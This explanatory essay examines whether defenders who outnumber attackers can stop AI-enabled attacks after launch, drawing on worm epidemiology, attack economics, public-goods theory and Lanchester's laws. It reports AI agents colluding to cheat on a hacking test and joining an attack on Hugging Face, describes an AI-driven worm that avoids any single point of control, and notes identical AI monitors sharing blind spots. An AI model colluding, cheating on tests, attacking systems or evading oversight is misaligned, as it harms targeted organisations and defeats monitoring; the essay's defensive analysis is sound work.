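# Self-propagating attacks and attacks that defenders can outnumber: when the number of defenders matters after launch

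## The claim that many defenders can stop a few attackers

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, and once released it keeps spreading even if its author does nothing more. A break-in that a person or an AI system carries out step by step takes new work at every stage. The intruder has to find a way in, steal a password, move on to the machines that matter and copy the files out. If defenders lock the stolen account, the break-in stops until the intruder finds another way to continue.

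Many people are optimistic about the risks from dangerous AI because they expect well-behaved AI systems to far outnumber harmful ones, and so to be able to stop them. This is easy to picture for the step-by-step break-in, where a hundred defenders watch one intruder, who runs out of money or ideas before they do. It is harder to say what those defenders should do about a program that is already on fifty thousand machines and still copying itself.

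### Worms, epidemics and launch

A pathogen is a virus, bacterium or other agent that causes disease. A contagious one spreads much as a worm does, with each victim becoming a source of further infections. A worm often gets into a machine through a software vulnerability, a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do things its makers never intended. The makers can issue a patch to correct the mistake, but it protects only the machines that have it installed. Installation is often slow. Part of the reason, according to Lohn (2025) in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, is that organisations cannot keep taking their systems offline for updates and that a bad update can itself do damage, as one from the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024 when it grounded airlines.

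An attack's launch is when the attacker releases or begins it. Everything earlier is preparation, such as writing the worm, growing the pathogen or studying the target. Standing defence is protection already in place at launch, like an installed patch or a vaccination. Mobilised defence is protection that people have to organise after they notice the attack, for instance by developing a vaccine against a new disease or tracing everyone a patient has met. Unlike standing defence, which works from the first minute, mobilised defence is delayed by the time it takes to notice that something is wrong, understand it and organise a response.

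Two numbers describe how fast an infection spreads. The reproduction number, written R, is the average number of new victims that each victim infects. An outbreak grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1. If R is 2, one case leads to two, then four, then eight, and the tenth round of infection adds 1,024 new victims. If R is 0.5, a thousand cases lead to 500, then 250, and the outbreak dies out. Standing defence lowers R. If each infected machine would otherwise infect two others, patching a random half of all machines brings R down to 1. The second number, the doubling time, is how long it takes for the number of infected people or machines to double. It depends on both R and the length of each round. At an R of 2, a disease that takes five days to pass from one person to the next doubles about every five days, and a worm that takes five minutes to pass between machines doubles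 about every five minutes.

### The argument and its proponents

The many-defenders argument has three premises:

1. Most capable AI systems, and most of the people who use them, will be on the side of defence.
2. More defenders means more protection where it is needed.
3. Defenders can act before the harm is done.

The claim's most prominent proponent is Yann LeCun, formerly the chief AI scientist at Meta. Muehlhauser's *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016) reproduces a Facebook post in which LeCun suggested responding to a malevolent general AI by building a narrow one whose only purpose was to destroy it. LeCun gave two reasons. Specialised programs already beat people at the tasks they are built for (a 30-dollar toy will win at chess), and the malevolent system would have to use part of its resources to take over the world while its opponent devoted everything to the fight. He labelled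 the post "not being really serious", and Muehlhauser, who took the label to cover this proposal, did not respond to it. The proposal assumes that both systems have the same computing power. That assumption seems doubtful if the attacker's program copies itself onto other people's machines, since each infected machine adds to the attacker's computing power.

By January 2024 LeCun was making the claim seriously. TIME asked him what would happen if someone who wanted to dominate gave an AI that goal. He replied that it would be "my good AI against your bad AI", and that smarter, good systems would take down the bad ones, as police and armies do. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of openly released AI. LeCun answered that many Americans have access to very powerful weapons, while the police keep the legal monopoly on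 force.

He was still unworried at the VivaTech conference in 2026. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he dismissed doomsday security scenarios by saying that email had brought spam and scams, and that people had fixed those too. But spam is an easy test for defenders, because a single message rarely does much harm and the sender has to keep sending, so the people who write the filters can learn from millions of attempts.

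LeCun's reasons mostly concern the quality of the defenders. He relies on a specialised defender, or on good actors staying ahead of bad ones because open release speeds up progress. Yoshua Bengio describes an argument based on numbers in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, but rejects it. According to that argument, if everyone had their own artificial general intelligence (an AI system at least as good as a human expert at nearly any mental task), the good systems would win because there are more good people. One argument can hold where the other fails, since more capable defenders might produce a vaccine sooner in a case where a thousand extra defenders of ordinary ability would add little.

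Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, comes closest to explaining how numbers would help. He collected nine arguments that computer attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders have it, including "There are more defenders than attackers." Nearly everyone with a computer has to protect it, and relatively few people attack. Defenders benefit from their numbers by sharing what they find. When one discovers a new technique, the others soon receive a signature for it, a pattern that lets their antivirus software recognise it, often automatically. Attackers also contribute involuntarily, when rival states spy on hackers' machines and the protective software on those machines catches techniques that nobody had seen before. The large number of defenders also creates a large market, which pays for better tools.

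Lohn expects AI defenders to keep sharing in this way, and thinks reliable AI agents could put several defenders on each target. But the same agents could also lower the skill an attack requires and give each attacker more helpers, and faster software development would give everyone more code to defend. He does not conclude which side gains overall.

### Will most capable AI be on the side of defence?

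Bengio's first objection is that a well-meaning owner does not guarantee a well-behaved system. He wrote in 2024 that nobody knows how to make a very capable AI behave as its developers intend, and that a system with an innocuous goal may find it useful to protect itself or gain power over its surroundings. We therefore can't count decent AI systems by counting decent owners. Fortune (2026) described Bengio as having become strikingly more optimistic in January 2026, but events later that year supported his earlier concern. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July some 1,200 OpenAI agents were helping one another to cheat on a hacking test, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

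One internal OpenAI model accounted for most of that activity, so the episode can't be used to estimate how AI systems in general would divide between attackers and defenders. It does show why counting them can mislead: if most of the world's AI systems are copies of a handful of models, they won't end up on one side or the other independently. A fault in one model can turn many copies into attackers at once, or make them all miss the same trick. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes this point about finance, where identical AI monitors can share the weaknesses of the systems they watch, and recommends building monitors on different models instead of adding copies of one. If ten independent monitors each miss a given attack one time in ten, all ten will miss it once in ten billion times, whereas ten identical copies will all miss it one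 time in ten.

The number of capable attackers can grow too. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Bengio had warned about open models, which anyone can download and alter. In his view, users can remove the filters that block malicious requests, and as the models get better at finding vulnerabilities, open release could give that skill to people who mean harm. This doesn't show that attackers would become a majority, but it does mean that the numbers of capable defenders and capable attackers rise together. LeCun leaves this out when he describes bad actors as always trailing behind.

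A separate problem is permission. Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, start from the fact that an AI system which does what its owners want acts for people and companies who have to obey the law. A hostile system can spread over every server it manages to hack, hire helpers with stolen money and manipulate people into serving it. LeCun's good AI, they conclude, may not be allowed to stop the bad one. They go through the legal forms that a defensive AI could take and find limits on each:

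- A private security company may defend its clients' systems but has few legal options beyond them.
- A police force can act only after someone has broken a law, and only on its own state's territory.
- An army can act abroad, at the risk of starting a war, and typically not against its own citizens.
- A security service can work in secret, with the same risk if the other side finds out.
- An AI that had taken over the functions of a state could do whatever the constitution allows, but it might need a democratic mandate of its own, and it is unclear whether the public would accept that.

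The owner's consent also matters. If a company loses control of its own system, it can invite others to shut the system down. If the owner wants the system to take power, or doesn't believe it is dangerous, perhaps only the police may step in, and only once the system has broken the law. Barten and Martin grant that lawful defenders have advantages an outlaw lacks, such as money, staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. Legislatures could also give defensive AI more freedom, though looser rules would carry their own dangers. Lohn similarly notes that companies and individuals today have very little right to strike back at attackers, and he thinks societies might loosen this restriction if AI attacks became too hard to resist in any other way.

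Legal limits hinder defenders when they have to act on other people's property. Anyone can patch their own computer without permission, but a worm copies itself onto thousands of strangers' machines, so stopping it can require work on computers the defenders don't own.

AI companies' own rules can also hinder defenders. During the July 2026 attack, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the intruders' commands with leading commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, ran it on their own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. LeCun could fairly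 cite this as evidence for open release, but it also means that the defenders could not use some of the most capable AI available for much of the work they needed to do.

### Where the kind of attack decides

Bengio's second objection is that defenders might lose even if they have most of the capable AI and are free to act. The result depends on the offence-defence balance, the relative advantage of attackers over defenders, and a hostile AI could choose a method that heavily favours the attacker. His main example is a biological weapon, which an attacker could develop in secret and release all at once, so that it spreads exponentially while the defenders look for a cure. Human armies rarely use such weapons because the disease may infect their own side, but that risk would not deter an AI bent on eliminating humanity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting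 that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it, but treats the wider question of how to steer the balance as open.

The premise that more defenders means more protection is questionable even for ordinary hacking. Lohn imagines a superior defensive AI that has found and closed a million possible openings, and an inferior attacker that knows only a thousand. If the defender has missed even one of those thousand, the attacker has a way in. Suppose the million made up 99.9 per cent of all openings and the attacker's thousand were drawn at random from the total. On average, one of the attacker's openings would still be unclosed. The defender does better if its AI finds everything the attacker finds, or if the attack needs several openings in a row and each failed attempt reveals something to the defender.

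Whether defenders can act before the harm is done depends even more on the kind of attack. When an intruder has to keep working, defenders can keep joining the response for as long as the intrusion lasts. When an attack spreads by itself, using its victims' resources to make new copies, defenders who arrive late face a bigger job each time the number of copies doubles. When an attack does all its damage at once, defenders have no chance to interrupt it.

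Defenders who cannot stop an attack after launch may still be able to stop it during preparation. Lohn thinks the time an attack takes helps defenders, because an intruder has to explore the target, gain a foothold and then widen it, sometimes returning to an earlier stage, and somebody may notice at each stage. He warns that AI could shorten such campaigns from months to weeks or days. Secret preparation, as in Bengio's pathogen example, gives defenders less to notice, but they can still install patches and build up other standing defences without knowing who is preparing what. Barten and Martin think that governments with political support could fairly easily block a project to build a dangerous AI system before anyone sets the system to work. They think this support is missing because too few people are aware of the problem.

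## Attacks that spread by themselves and attacks that need their attacker

If the attacker vanished one minute after launch, a worm or a contagious pathogen would go on spreading. A break-in run by hand would stop at whatever stage the intruder had reached, because nobody would be left to send commands, pay bills or steal passwords. The loss would be limited to the files already copied.

The vanishing-attacker test separates self-propagating attacks from attacker-sustained ones by whether the attack would continue without the attacker. In a self-propagating attack, the copies use the victims' resources to make more copies, with no further action by the attacker. A virus uses the cells of the person it infects, and a worm uses the processor and network connection of the machine it enters. An attacker-sustained attack stops, or soon fades, when the attacker stops working on it.

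The choice of one minute is arbitrary. The important question is whether the remaining harm depends on anything the attacker has yet to do, and in a long attack the answer can change from week to week. An intruder who vanishes a minute into a break-in has probably achieved nothing, but after a month the same intruder may have left behind a program that will wipe every disk at a later date.

### Continuing effort and growth

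An explosion also carries on without its attacker, since the building falls down whether or not the bomber is still around. But one explosion doesn't cause more explosions. The test therefore conflates whether an attack needs continuing effort with whether it grows by itself. Either can be true without the other, so there are four combinations.

| | Does not grow by itself | Grows by itself |
|---|---|---|
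| **Needs no effort after launch** | Explosion; release of a non-contagious poison | Contagious pathogen; worm |
| **Needs continuing effort** | Flood of junk traffic; intrusion run by hand | Botnet that recruits machines by itself but does harm only on orders |

In a flood of junk traffic, the attacker sends a website so many requests that the site can't serve its real visitors. A botnet is a network of hijacked machines that an operator controls remotely.

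Explosions and poison releases are single-release attacks, so after launch defenders can only rescue and repair. Suppose an explosion injures 1,000 people and each medical team can treat ten a day. Doubling the teams from ten to twenty cuts the treatment time from ten days to five, which will save some patients who would have died waiting, but it won't change the number of people the explosion injured. A slower attack, such as poison in a reservoir, gives defenders time to warn people who haven't drunk the water yet, but the amount of poison was fixed at launch.

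Suppose the 1,000 people have a contagious disease instead. A team that isolates a patient early also protects everyone that patient would have infected, so defenders can still reduce the number of victims after launch. But they can also fall behind, because more people become infected while they work.

Confusing attacks that need no further effort from the attacker with attacks that spread can lead to two mistakes. One is to treat a pandemic as a very large explosion and give up on the response while most of the eventual victims are still healthy. The other is to treat an explosion as a fast pandemic and rely on help that arrives afterwards, when only prevention and standing defence, such as a guard who searches vehicles at the gate, could have limited the number of victims. Some attacks have features of both. If an attacker released a contagious pathogen in fifty cities on the same day,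 many people would be infected before anyone could respond, and the disease would then spread from all of them.

### Botnets, outside servers and hosted AI agents

Botnets are hard to classify because recruiting the machines and doing harm with them can depend on the attacker to different degrees. In *Surviving DDoS Attacks*, Kandula describes a hacker who takes over tens of thousands of machines with a worm and then uses them to flood a web server, which is called a distributed denial of service (DDoS) attack. The machines fetch files and search the site's databases until the server has little time left for other users.

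If this hacker disappears before ordering the flood, the worm keeps infecting machines but the flood never starts. If she disappears during the flood, the machines only carry out the orders they already have. Defenders therefore have the separate jobs of withstanding the flood, which lasts only while somebody directs it, and cleaning and patching the hijacked machines, whose number can grow without her. Seizing the channel that carries her orders would help against the flood, but the machines would stay infected, and anyone who later regained control of them would have a larger botnet.

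Outnumbering the attacker is hard even in the part of the attack that needs her. In Kandula's example, the hijacked machines' requests look exactly like those of legitimate users, so the server's defenders can't filter them out by appearance. *Withstanding Multimillion-Node Botnets* (2008) estimated that a botnet of several million typical machines could send terabits of traffic per second, from almost every part of the internet. One attacker can bring more machines to a flood than the target's defenders have, because most of the machines she uses belong to other people.

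A worm may also depend on something outside its victims. Suppose each new copy has to download part of its program from a server that the attacker rents. If the attacker vanishes, the worm keeps spreading until the rent runs out or the hosting company removes the server. It would therefore look self-propagating a minute after the attacker vanishes, but might not a month later. The server matters more to defenders than the classification, because one person who gets the server shut down stops the copying everywhere. An attacker who foresees this can use several servers, or write the worm so that its copies pass the missing part to one another.

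Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm that uses a language model to choose how to attack each target, and tested it on an isolated network. The model runs on machines the worm has taken over, so no AI company can cut off its access, and the worm has no single point of control that defenders could remove to stop the spread. But small devices such as internet-connected sensors can't run the model, so the copies on them send requests to an infected machine with a powerful enough graphics processor. Cleaning that machine should leave those copies unable to plan further attacks, unless they can reach another one like it.

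AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, make it less clear who the attacker is. Suppose a criminal tells an agent to break into a hundred companies and then vanishes. Like a worm, the agent may work through the list for days without human help. Unlike a worm, it runs on computers that belong to an AI company or a cloud provider, and it stops if they close the account. A successful break-in also doesn't by itself give the agent more computing power for the next one.

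It seems better to count the agent and the computers it runs on as the attacker here. If those vanished, the attack would stop, so it is attacker-sustained even though no person sustains it. This is also the only sensible way to apply the test when no person gave the agent its goal. Such an attack can still be very large, since whoever runs one agent can start several hundred more. The attack becomes self-propagating when the agent copies itself onto its victims' machines and works from there.

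An agent that rents extra servers with stolen money falls between these two kinds of attack. It grows, but the servers' lawful owners can switch it off once they know what it is doing. This gives defenders an advantage only if the owners are willing to act.

### The cost of one more victim

Attacks also differ in how much each additional victim costs the attacker. If preparation costs F and each victim costs a further m, an attack on n victims costs F + mn. Suppose a team that breaks into companies by hand spends $20,000 on each, or $2 million on a hundred, while a worm costs $1 million to write and nothing per copy. The worm then costs $10,000 per victim if it reaches a hundred victims, and $10 per victim if it reaches a hundred thousand.

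Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, distinguishes scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on the number of people attacked, from targeted attacks, which take some effort for each person. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* reports his explanation at a workshop that a scalable attacker's rewards grow in proportion to the number of victims while costs grow more slowly, so it is profitable to attack everyone as often as possible. A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people and has to choose victims worth much more than average. Such victims are rare (Herley notes that fewer than 2 per cent of people in the United States have above-average wealth), and he thinks this helps explain why so many careless internet users come to no harm.

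Some scalable attacks do not spread by themselves. Spam is scalable because a million messages cost little more than a thousand, but the sender still has to send them. With a worm, the victims' machines do the sending. Guan and colleagues put the cost of each additional machine at near zero for ordinary worms. Their own worm needs a language model to analyze every target, which takes expensive hardware, but it runs the model on stolen machines, so they put the attacker's cost per new infection at zero. They are worried about the combination of attacks tailored to each target and zero cost per infection. Expert human teams have long been able to tailor attacks, but the work was so expensive that they mostly kept it for valuable targets.

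The cost per additional victim, m, matters to the many-defenders argument because a large defence can use up the attacker's budget. An attacker with budget B and fixed cost F can afford (B − F)/m victims. If extra defenders double the work that each break-in takes, m doubles and the number of victims halves, so the team with $2 million manages fifty companies instead of a hundred. When m is close to zero, the budget no longer limits the attack, which can reach every machine it is able to enter. Defenders can reduce that number by patching machines, but they can't make the attacker run out of money.

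The economist Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, has a model of this contest. The chance that a system keeps working depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's effort. A unit of effort costs the defender c and the attacker d. The defender gains v if the system works, and the attacker gains w if it fails. Comparing the two cost-benefit ratios gives the outcome:

- If c/v is smaller than d/w, the attacker gives up, and the defender does just enough to keep it that way.
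- If c/v is larger than d/w, the defender has to make the greatest effort possible, and the attacker pushes just hard enough to keep the defender there.

Self-propagation makes d very small for an attacker who wants more victims, which puts most defenders in the unfavourable case. Varian's model fits worms only loosely, because its attacker chooses how much effort to make, while a worm that has been released spreads without any such choice. The model still shows why a strong defence can discourage an intruder who must put effort into every attempt, but may not discourage someone who only has to make the effort once.

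A self-propagating attack can still be expensive to prepare, and a criminal who wants money usually has more work to do for each victim, such as negotiating a ransom or recruiting people to move stolen funds. Defenders can reduce the profits at that stage, for example by freezing accounts. This won't help much against an attacker who only wants to cause damage, because the damage doesn't depend on collecting money.

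### Summed effort, best shot and weakest link

Whether extra defenders add protection also depends on how their efforts combine. Economists have studied this question for public goods, which are benefits that everybody shares once somebody has supplied them. They had traditionally assumed that the amount supplied was the sum of what each person contributed. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. If xᵢ is the effort of defender i, and X is the protection that all n defenders share, the three rules are:

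- **Summed effort:** X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. The total decides.
- **Best shot:** X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). The single best effort decides.
- **Weakest link:** X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). The poorest effort decides.

Varian illustrates them with a city under attack. The strength of the city's wall may depend on the builders' total work, or on the wall's height at its lowest point. If the city has several walls, one inside another, perhaps only the highest matters.

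The economist Scott Barrett, in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), applies the same rules to countries. Cuts in greenhouse gases are summed, because it makes no difference where they happen. The knowledge of how to make a polio vaccine was a best shot, because researchers in the United States developed two vaccines that the rest of the world could use. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link problem, because it fails if one country doesn't eliminate the disease. Barrett's later book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) is organised around these categories. Anomaly (2009), in *Book Review*, highlights its example of a missile system that diverts an asteroid, which one country could build on behalf of everyone.

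To see how much the rule matters, suppose ten defenders make efforts of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. Ten more then join them, with efforts of 2 through 11. The newcomers make slightly more effort on average than the original ten, and every row of the table uses the same newcomers.

| How efforts combine | Protection from the first ten | Protection after ten more join | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed effort | 55 | 120 | More than doubles |
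| Best shot | 10 | 11 | Rises by a tenth |
| Weakest link | 1 | 1 | None |

Under the weakest-link rule, newcomers can reduce everyone's protection, because each is another person who may make too little effort. If one of them made an effort of only 0.5, protection would fall by half. Varian reaches a similar result by assuming that some people find effort more burdensome than others do. With summed effort, protection depends on the person who finds effort least burdensome, and a larger group is likely to include someone who finds it even less so. Under the weakest-link rule, protection depends on the person who finds effort most burdensome, so systems become less reliable as the group grows.

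The table assumes that each defender works only on their own part. If the newcomers could instead spend their 65 units of effort strengthening whichever of the original ten links needed it, they could bring every link up to 12. Protection would then rise from 1 to 12, a far larger proportional gain than in the summed case. So extra defenders can be very valuable against a weakest-link problem if they can find the weak points and have permission to work on them.

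The table also assumes that the first ten don't relax when help arrives, but Varian shows that they might. Suppose everyone has the same costs and benefits, each person decides alone how much to do, and efforts are summed. Each person stops when another unit of effort would cost them more than they would personally gain from it. That point depends on the total effort and not on who supplied it, so the total stays the same however many people join, and newcomers only replace work that others would have done. The total that would be best for the group rises with its size, so the shortfall grows. This could well apply to a thousand companies that each hope the others will pay for monitoring, but it needn't apply to a thousand AI systems under one owner, who can tell them all to keep working.

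Hirshleifer found that people's tendency to contribute too little is considerably weaker when protection depends on the weakest link than when it depends on summed effort, and stronger when it depends on the best shot. Shirking as the weakest link reduces the shirker's own protection, but people may lose nothing by leaving the best shot to others. Hirshleifer suggests that the weakest-link result helps explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

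### Deciding which rule applies

Security may not always be a weakest-link problem, even though an attacker needs only one way in. In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Michael Brooks, an economist at the University of Tasmania, doubts that the weakest-link rule fits even its best-known example, Hirshleifer's imaginary island of Anarchia. Each landowner on this low-lying island builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast, and the sea floods the whole island over the lowest one. Brooks points out that a nervous landowner could build a dyke around all of their own land, including the side that faces the neighbour.

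He works this out for a square island shared equally by two people. A common dyke around the coast takes four side-lengths. If one owner encloses only their own half, that takes three, and the neighbour, who can use the dyke down the middle, needs two more. Separate protection therefore takes five side-lengths instead of four, but the first owner is safe whatever the neighbour does.

Computer owners can often protect themselves by patching their own machines and cutting their network off from a careless supplier's, though this means some duplicated work and lost convenience. Countries are less able to protect themselves when the threat is a disease. Barrett classes defence against a bioterrorist attack as a weakest-link problem because a pathogen released in any country would leave all the others vulnerable. He expects each country to spend too little on preventing an attack, since most of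 the benefit goes to others and it can't rely on them to do the same. Countries would instead put more into limiting the damage at home, such as by stockpiling vaccines.

A different objection concerns attackers who target everyone at once. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) notes that most internet users seem to get through each year unharmed, which would be strange if one weak point were enough to ruin them. The paper explains this by arguing that a mass attacker faces a summed-effort defence, because the attack has to be profitable on average and not just in a few lucky cases. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

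This protection depends on the attacker's cost for each additional victim. If a program running on stolen machines could look up the dogs' names for free, the attack would no longer have to be profitable on average, and each person's weakest point would expose them again. A worm that adapts to its targets could expose companies in the same way, if their weaknesses have so far taken too much effort to look for.

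Defence against a single worm can involve all three rules. Patching machines across the internet is close to summed effort, because each patched machine lowers the worm's reproduction number a little. Keeping the worm out of one company is closer to a weakest-link problem, since a single unpatched laptop may let it in. Finding a way to disable the worm is a best-shot problem, because one analyst who finds one can publish it for everyone.

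Some cases fall between these rules. In his 1985 correction to the original article, Hirshleifer ranks the efforts from smallest to largest and gives each a weight, so that X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. This formula gives summed effort when every weight is 1, and the weakest link when the first weight is 1 and the rest are 0. A company network probably falls between the two. The worst-protected laptop matters most because the worm may enter there, but well-protected machines elsewhere limit how far it spreads.

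An intrusion run by hand may also begin at a weak link, but defenders can then move people to the part of the network under attack, where the strength of the defense is much closer to the sum of their efforts. Lanchester's laws, formulas for how two fighting forces wear each other down, cover the advantage of numbers in such contests. Against a worm whose infections double every five minutes, defenders have very little time to move anyone, and they may have to strengthen thousands of weak links at once.

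## When outnumbering the attacker works

### Lanchester's laws

The value of sending more defenders to a network under attack depends on whether everyone who arrives can join the fight. During the First World War, Frederick Lanchester in England and M. Osipov in Russia separately wrote equations that show how much this matters. Two results are now named after Lanchester, one for battles in which spare fighters have to wait and one for battles in which everyone can fight at once.

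The linear law describes a battle fought as a series of duels, as between two lines of spearmen. Each soldier can fight only one opponent at a time, so the larger army's extra soldiers stand behind the line until someone falls. Let D be the number of defenders still able to fight and A the number of attackers. Suppose k duels are going on at once. In each duel, the attacker puts defenders out of action at a rate α, and the defender puts attackers out of action at a rate δ. Writing dD/dt for the change in D per unit of time, the losses are:

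- dD/dt = −αk
- dA/dt = −δk

Multiplying the first line by δ and the second by α makes the right-hand sides equal, so δD − αA stays the same throughout the battle. If all the fighters are equally good, D − A stays the same, so when 300 defenders meet 200 attackers, the defenders win with 100 left.

The square law describes aimed fire from a distance. Now every fighter can shoot at once, and several can shoot at the same opponent, so each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting:

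- dD/dt = −αA
- dA/dt = −δD

Multiplying the first line by δD and the second by αA again makes the right-hand sides equal. Now δD² − αA² stays constant, so a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers. If individual fighters on both sides are equally effective, 300 defenders who meet 200 attackers finish with √(300² − 200²), or about 224. They lose about 76 people, instead of the 200 they would lose under the linear law. A force of 600 defenders would lose only about 34, because a larger force ends the battle sooner.

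Suppose instead that the 300 defenders are split evenly among three posts that can't help one another, and the 200 attackers take the posts one at a time. The attackers are down to √(200² − 100²), or about 173, after the first post, about 141 after the second, and 100 after the third. The defenders lose everyone, even though they started with 50% more people than the attackers.

| | Linear law | Square law |
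|---|---|---|
| **300 defenders together** | Defenders win, 100 left | Defenders win, about 224 left |
| **Three separate posts of 100** | Defenders win, 100 left | Attackers win, 100 left |

Splitting up does the defenders no harm under the linear law, because their extra people would only have been waiting their turn to fight. Under the square law, it loses them the battle, because only defenders who are present at the fight add to their side's strength.

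The square law also requires more skill to make up for smaller numbers. To match its opponent, a force outnumbered three to one needs fighters three times as effective under the linear law and nine times as effective under the square law. Real battles rarely fit either law neatly, and some military analysts use an exponent of 1.5 as a compromise. The evidence from ants is mixed too. Researchers confirmed the square law for battles between Australian meat ants and Argentine ants, but not for fire ants.

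Unlike enemies in a battle, intruders seldom put the defenders out of action, so it may be more useful to count footholds, the accounts and machines that the intruder controls. Suppose an intruder has 20 footholds and gains four more each day, while each responder can close two a day. Two responders keep the number steady. Three reduce it by two a day and finish in ten days. Six reduce it by eight a day and finish in two and a half days, so doubling the team makes the work four times as fast. This works because the intruder's gains depend on the intruder's own effort and not on the number of footholds already taken.

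The example assumes that all six responders can work on the same network. Ten companies with three responders each have thirty in total, but an intruder who attacks one company at a time may face only three at once. To bring in the others, the company under attack has to ask for help, give outsiders access to its systems and explain how those systems work while the intruder continues the attack.

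### When both sides grow

Extra defenders may also help less than expected if the attacker's side grows too. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) write an attacker's expected success as E[S] = F(A, D), where A and D are now the two sides' investments, and examine how it changes as both investments grow in the same proportion. In their two main examples, a ground invasion and a search for software vulnerabilities, growth helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

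In the invasion, the attacker chooses where to strike, and the defender, who can't tell where that will be, spreads out evenly. Their illustration has ten possible places and an attacker who needs twice the defender's strength at a place to break through. Suppose each place has room for 1,000 soldiers from each side, and the attackers lose two soldiers for every defender in their way. With equal armies, the formula gives these results:

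| Soldiers on each side | Defenders at each place | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 800 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 1,200 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 800 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 0 |

When the armies are small, the defender is spread thin across all ten places, so a larger attacking force means that more soldiers break through. But the attacker can't fit more than 1,000 soldiers into one place, and the defender keeps adding people at every place. Once each place has 500 defenders, no attackers get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the first effect gap exploitation and the second defensive saturation.

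Their second example concerns zero days, vulnerabilities that an attacker has found and the defenders haven't. The defender here is everyone with an interest in fixing the software, taken together. If the software has N vulnerabilities and each unit of effort finds one at random, the attacker can expect this many zero days, as long as neither side's effort exceeds N:

E[S] = A × (N − D)/N

If a program has 100 vulnerabilities and each side finds ten, the attacker has nine that the defenders have missed. That number rises to 25 if each side finds 50, then falls to nine if each finds 90 and to zero if each finds all 100. Outnumbering the attacker lowers the peak. If the defenders always make twice the attacker's effort, the peak is only 12.5, but it still comes when the defenders have found half the vulnerabilities.

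This matters for AI tools that search for vulnerabilities, since better tools raise both sides' effort at once. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect such tools to help attackers first, and defenders in the long run if defenders can find most vulnerabilities faster than programmers introduce new ones. They add that automated tools may find the same vulnerabilities more often than people do, which would favour the defender from the start.

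Four conditions are together enough to produce the pattern:

- Full defensive coverage of any one point stops the attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find a point with too little cover.
- The attack as a whole succeeds if it succeeds at any point, and fails if it fails at all of them.

Missile defence probably breaks the second condition. If each interceptor has a chance P of destroying its missile, and each missile that gets past has a chance Q of hitting the ship, the expected number of hits from A missiles against D interceptors is Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A). Suppose P is 0.8, Q is 1, and the ship fires two interceptors at every missile. On average, four of 100 missiles hit the ship, or 40 of 1,000. Doubling both sides doubles the expected hits, because interceptors would get in one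 another's way before there were enough to form a complete wall. The defender does better with more interceptors per missile. Three per missile would cut the expected hits from 1,000 missiles to eight.

The first condition seems doubtful for software. In the formula, a vulnerability is harmless once any defender has found it, but finding it doesn't patch everyone's machines. A collective defender could find all 100 vulnerabilities while most of its members stayed exposed to several of them for months.

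A larger limitation for questions about what happens after launch is that the model has only one round. Both sides commit everything at once, so no reinforcements arrive. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that more rounds wouldn't usually change the pattern, but they had not explored this in depth, and they left attacks with pathogens to later work. The model fits an intruder or an army better than it fits a worm, because a worm's strength comes mostly from the machines it takes over after launch, not from what its author invested.

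### Layers of defence

Defenders who can't close every gap can still layer several imperfect barriers. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2025) calculated how many barriers it would take to hold off AI attackers that are numerous and inventive. He starts from the fact that today's worms and botnets repeat one technique, so a target that withstands it once will typically withstand every repetition, whereas AI could make each attempt different.

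If each layer fails with probability p, an attempt gets through n layers with probability pⁿ. The probability L that at least one of N attempts succeeds is:

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N

Suppose each layer stops nine in ten of the attempts that reach it. Three layers let through one attempt in a thousand, so an attacker who makes a thousand attempts has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Six layers let through one in a million, which cuts that chance to 0.1 per cent. For a small risk L, the number of attempts N that n layers can tolerate is roughly L/pⁿ, where p is the fraction of attempts each layer lets through. In this example, the attacker therefore needs ten times as many attempts for each added layer to keep the same chance of success.

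Even weak layers of defence help. Lohn calculates that if ten layers each fail 43 per cent of the time, five attackers together have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of a breach. But each layer that weak multiplies the tolerable number of attempts by only 2.3, so offsetting a millionfold increase in attempts would take about sixteen more layers. That is a lot of extra equipment for one company, and Lohn acknowledges that each defence may slow people's work, annoy users or cost money.

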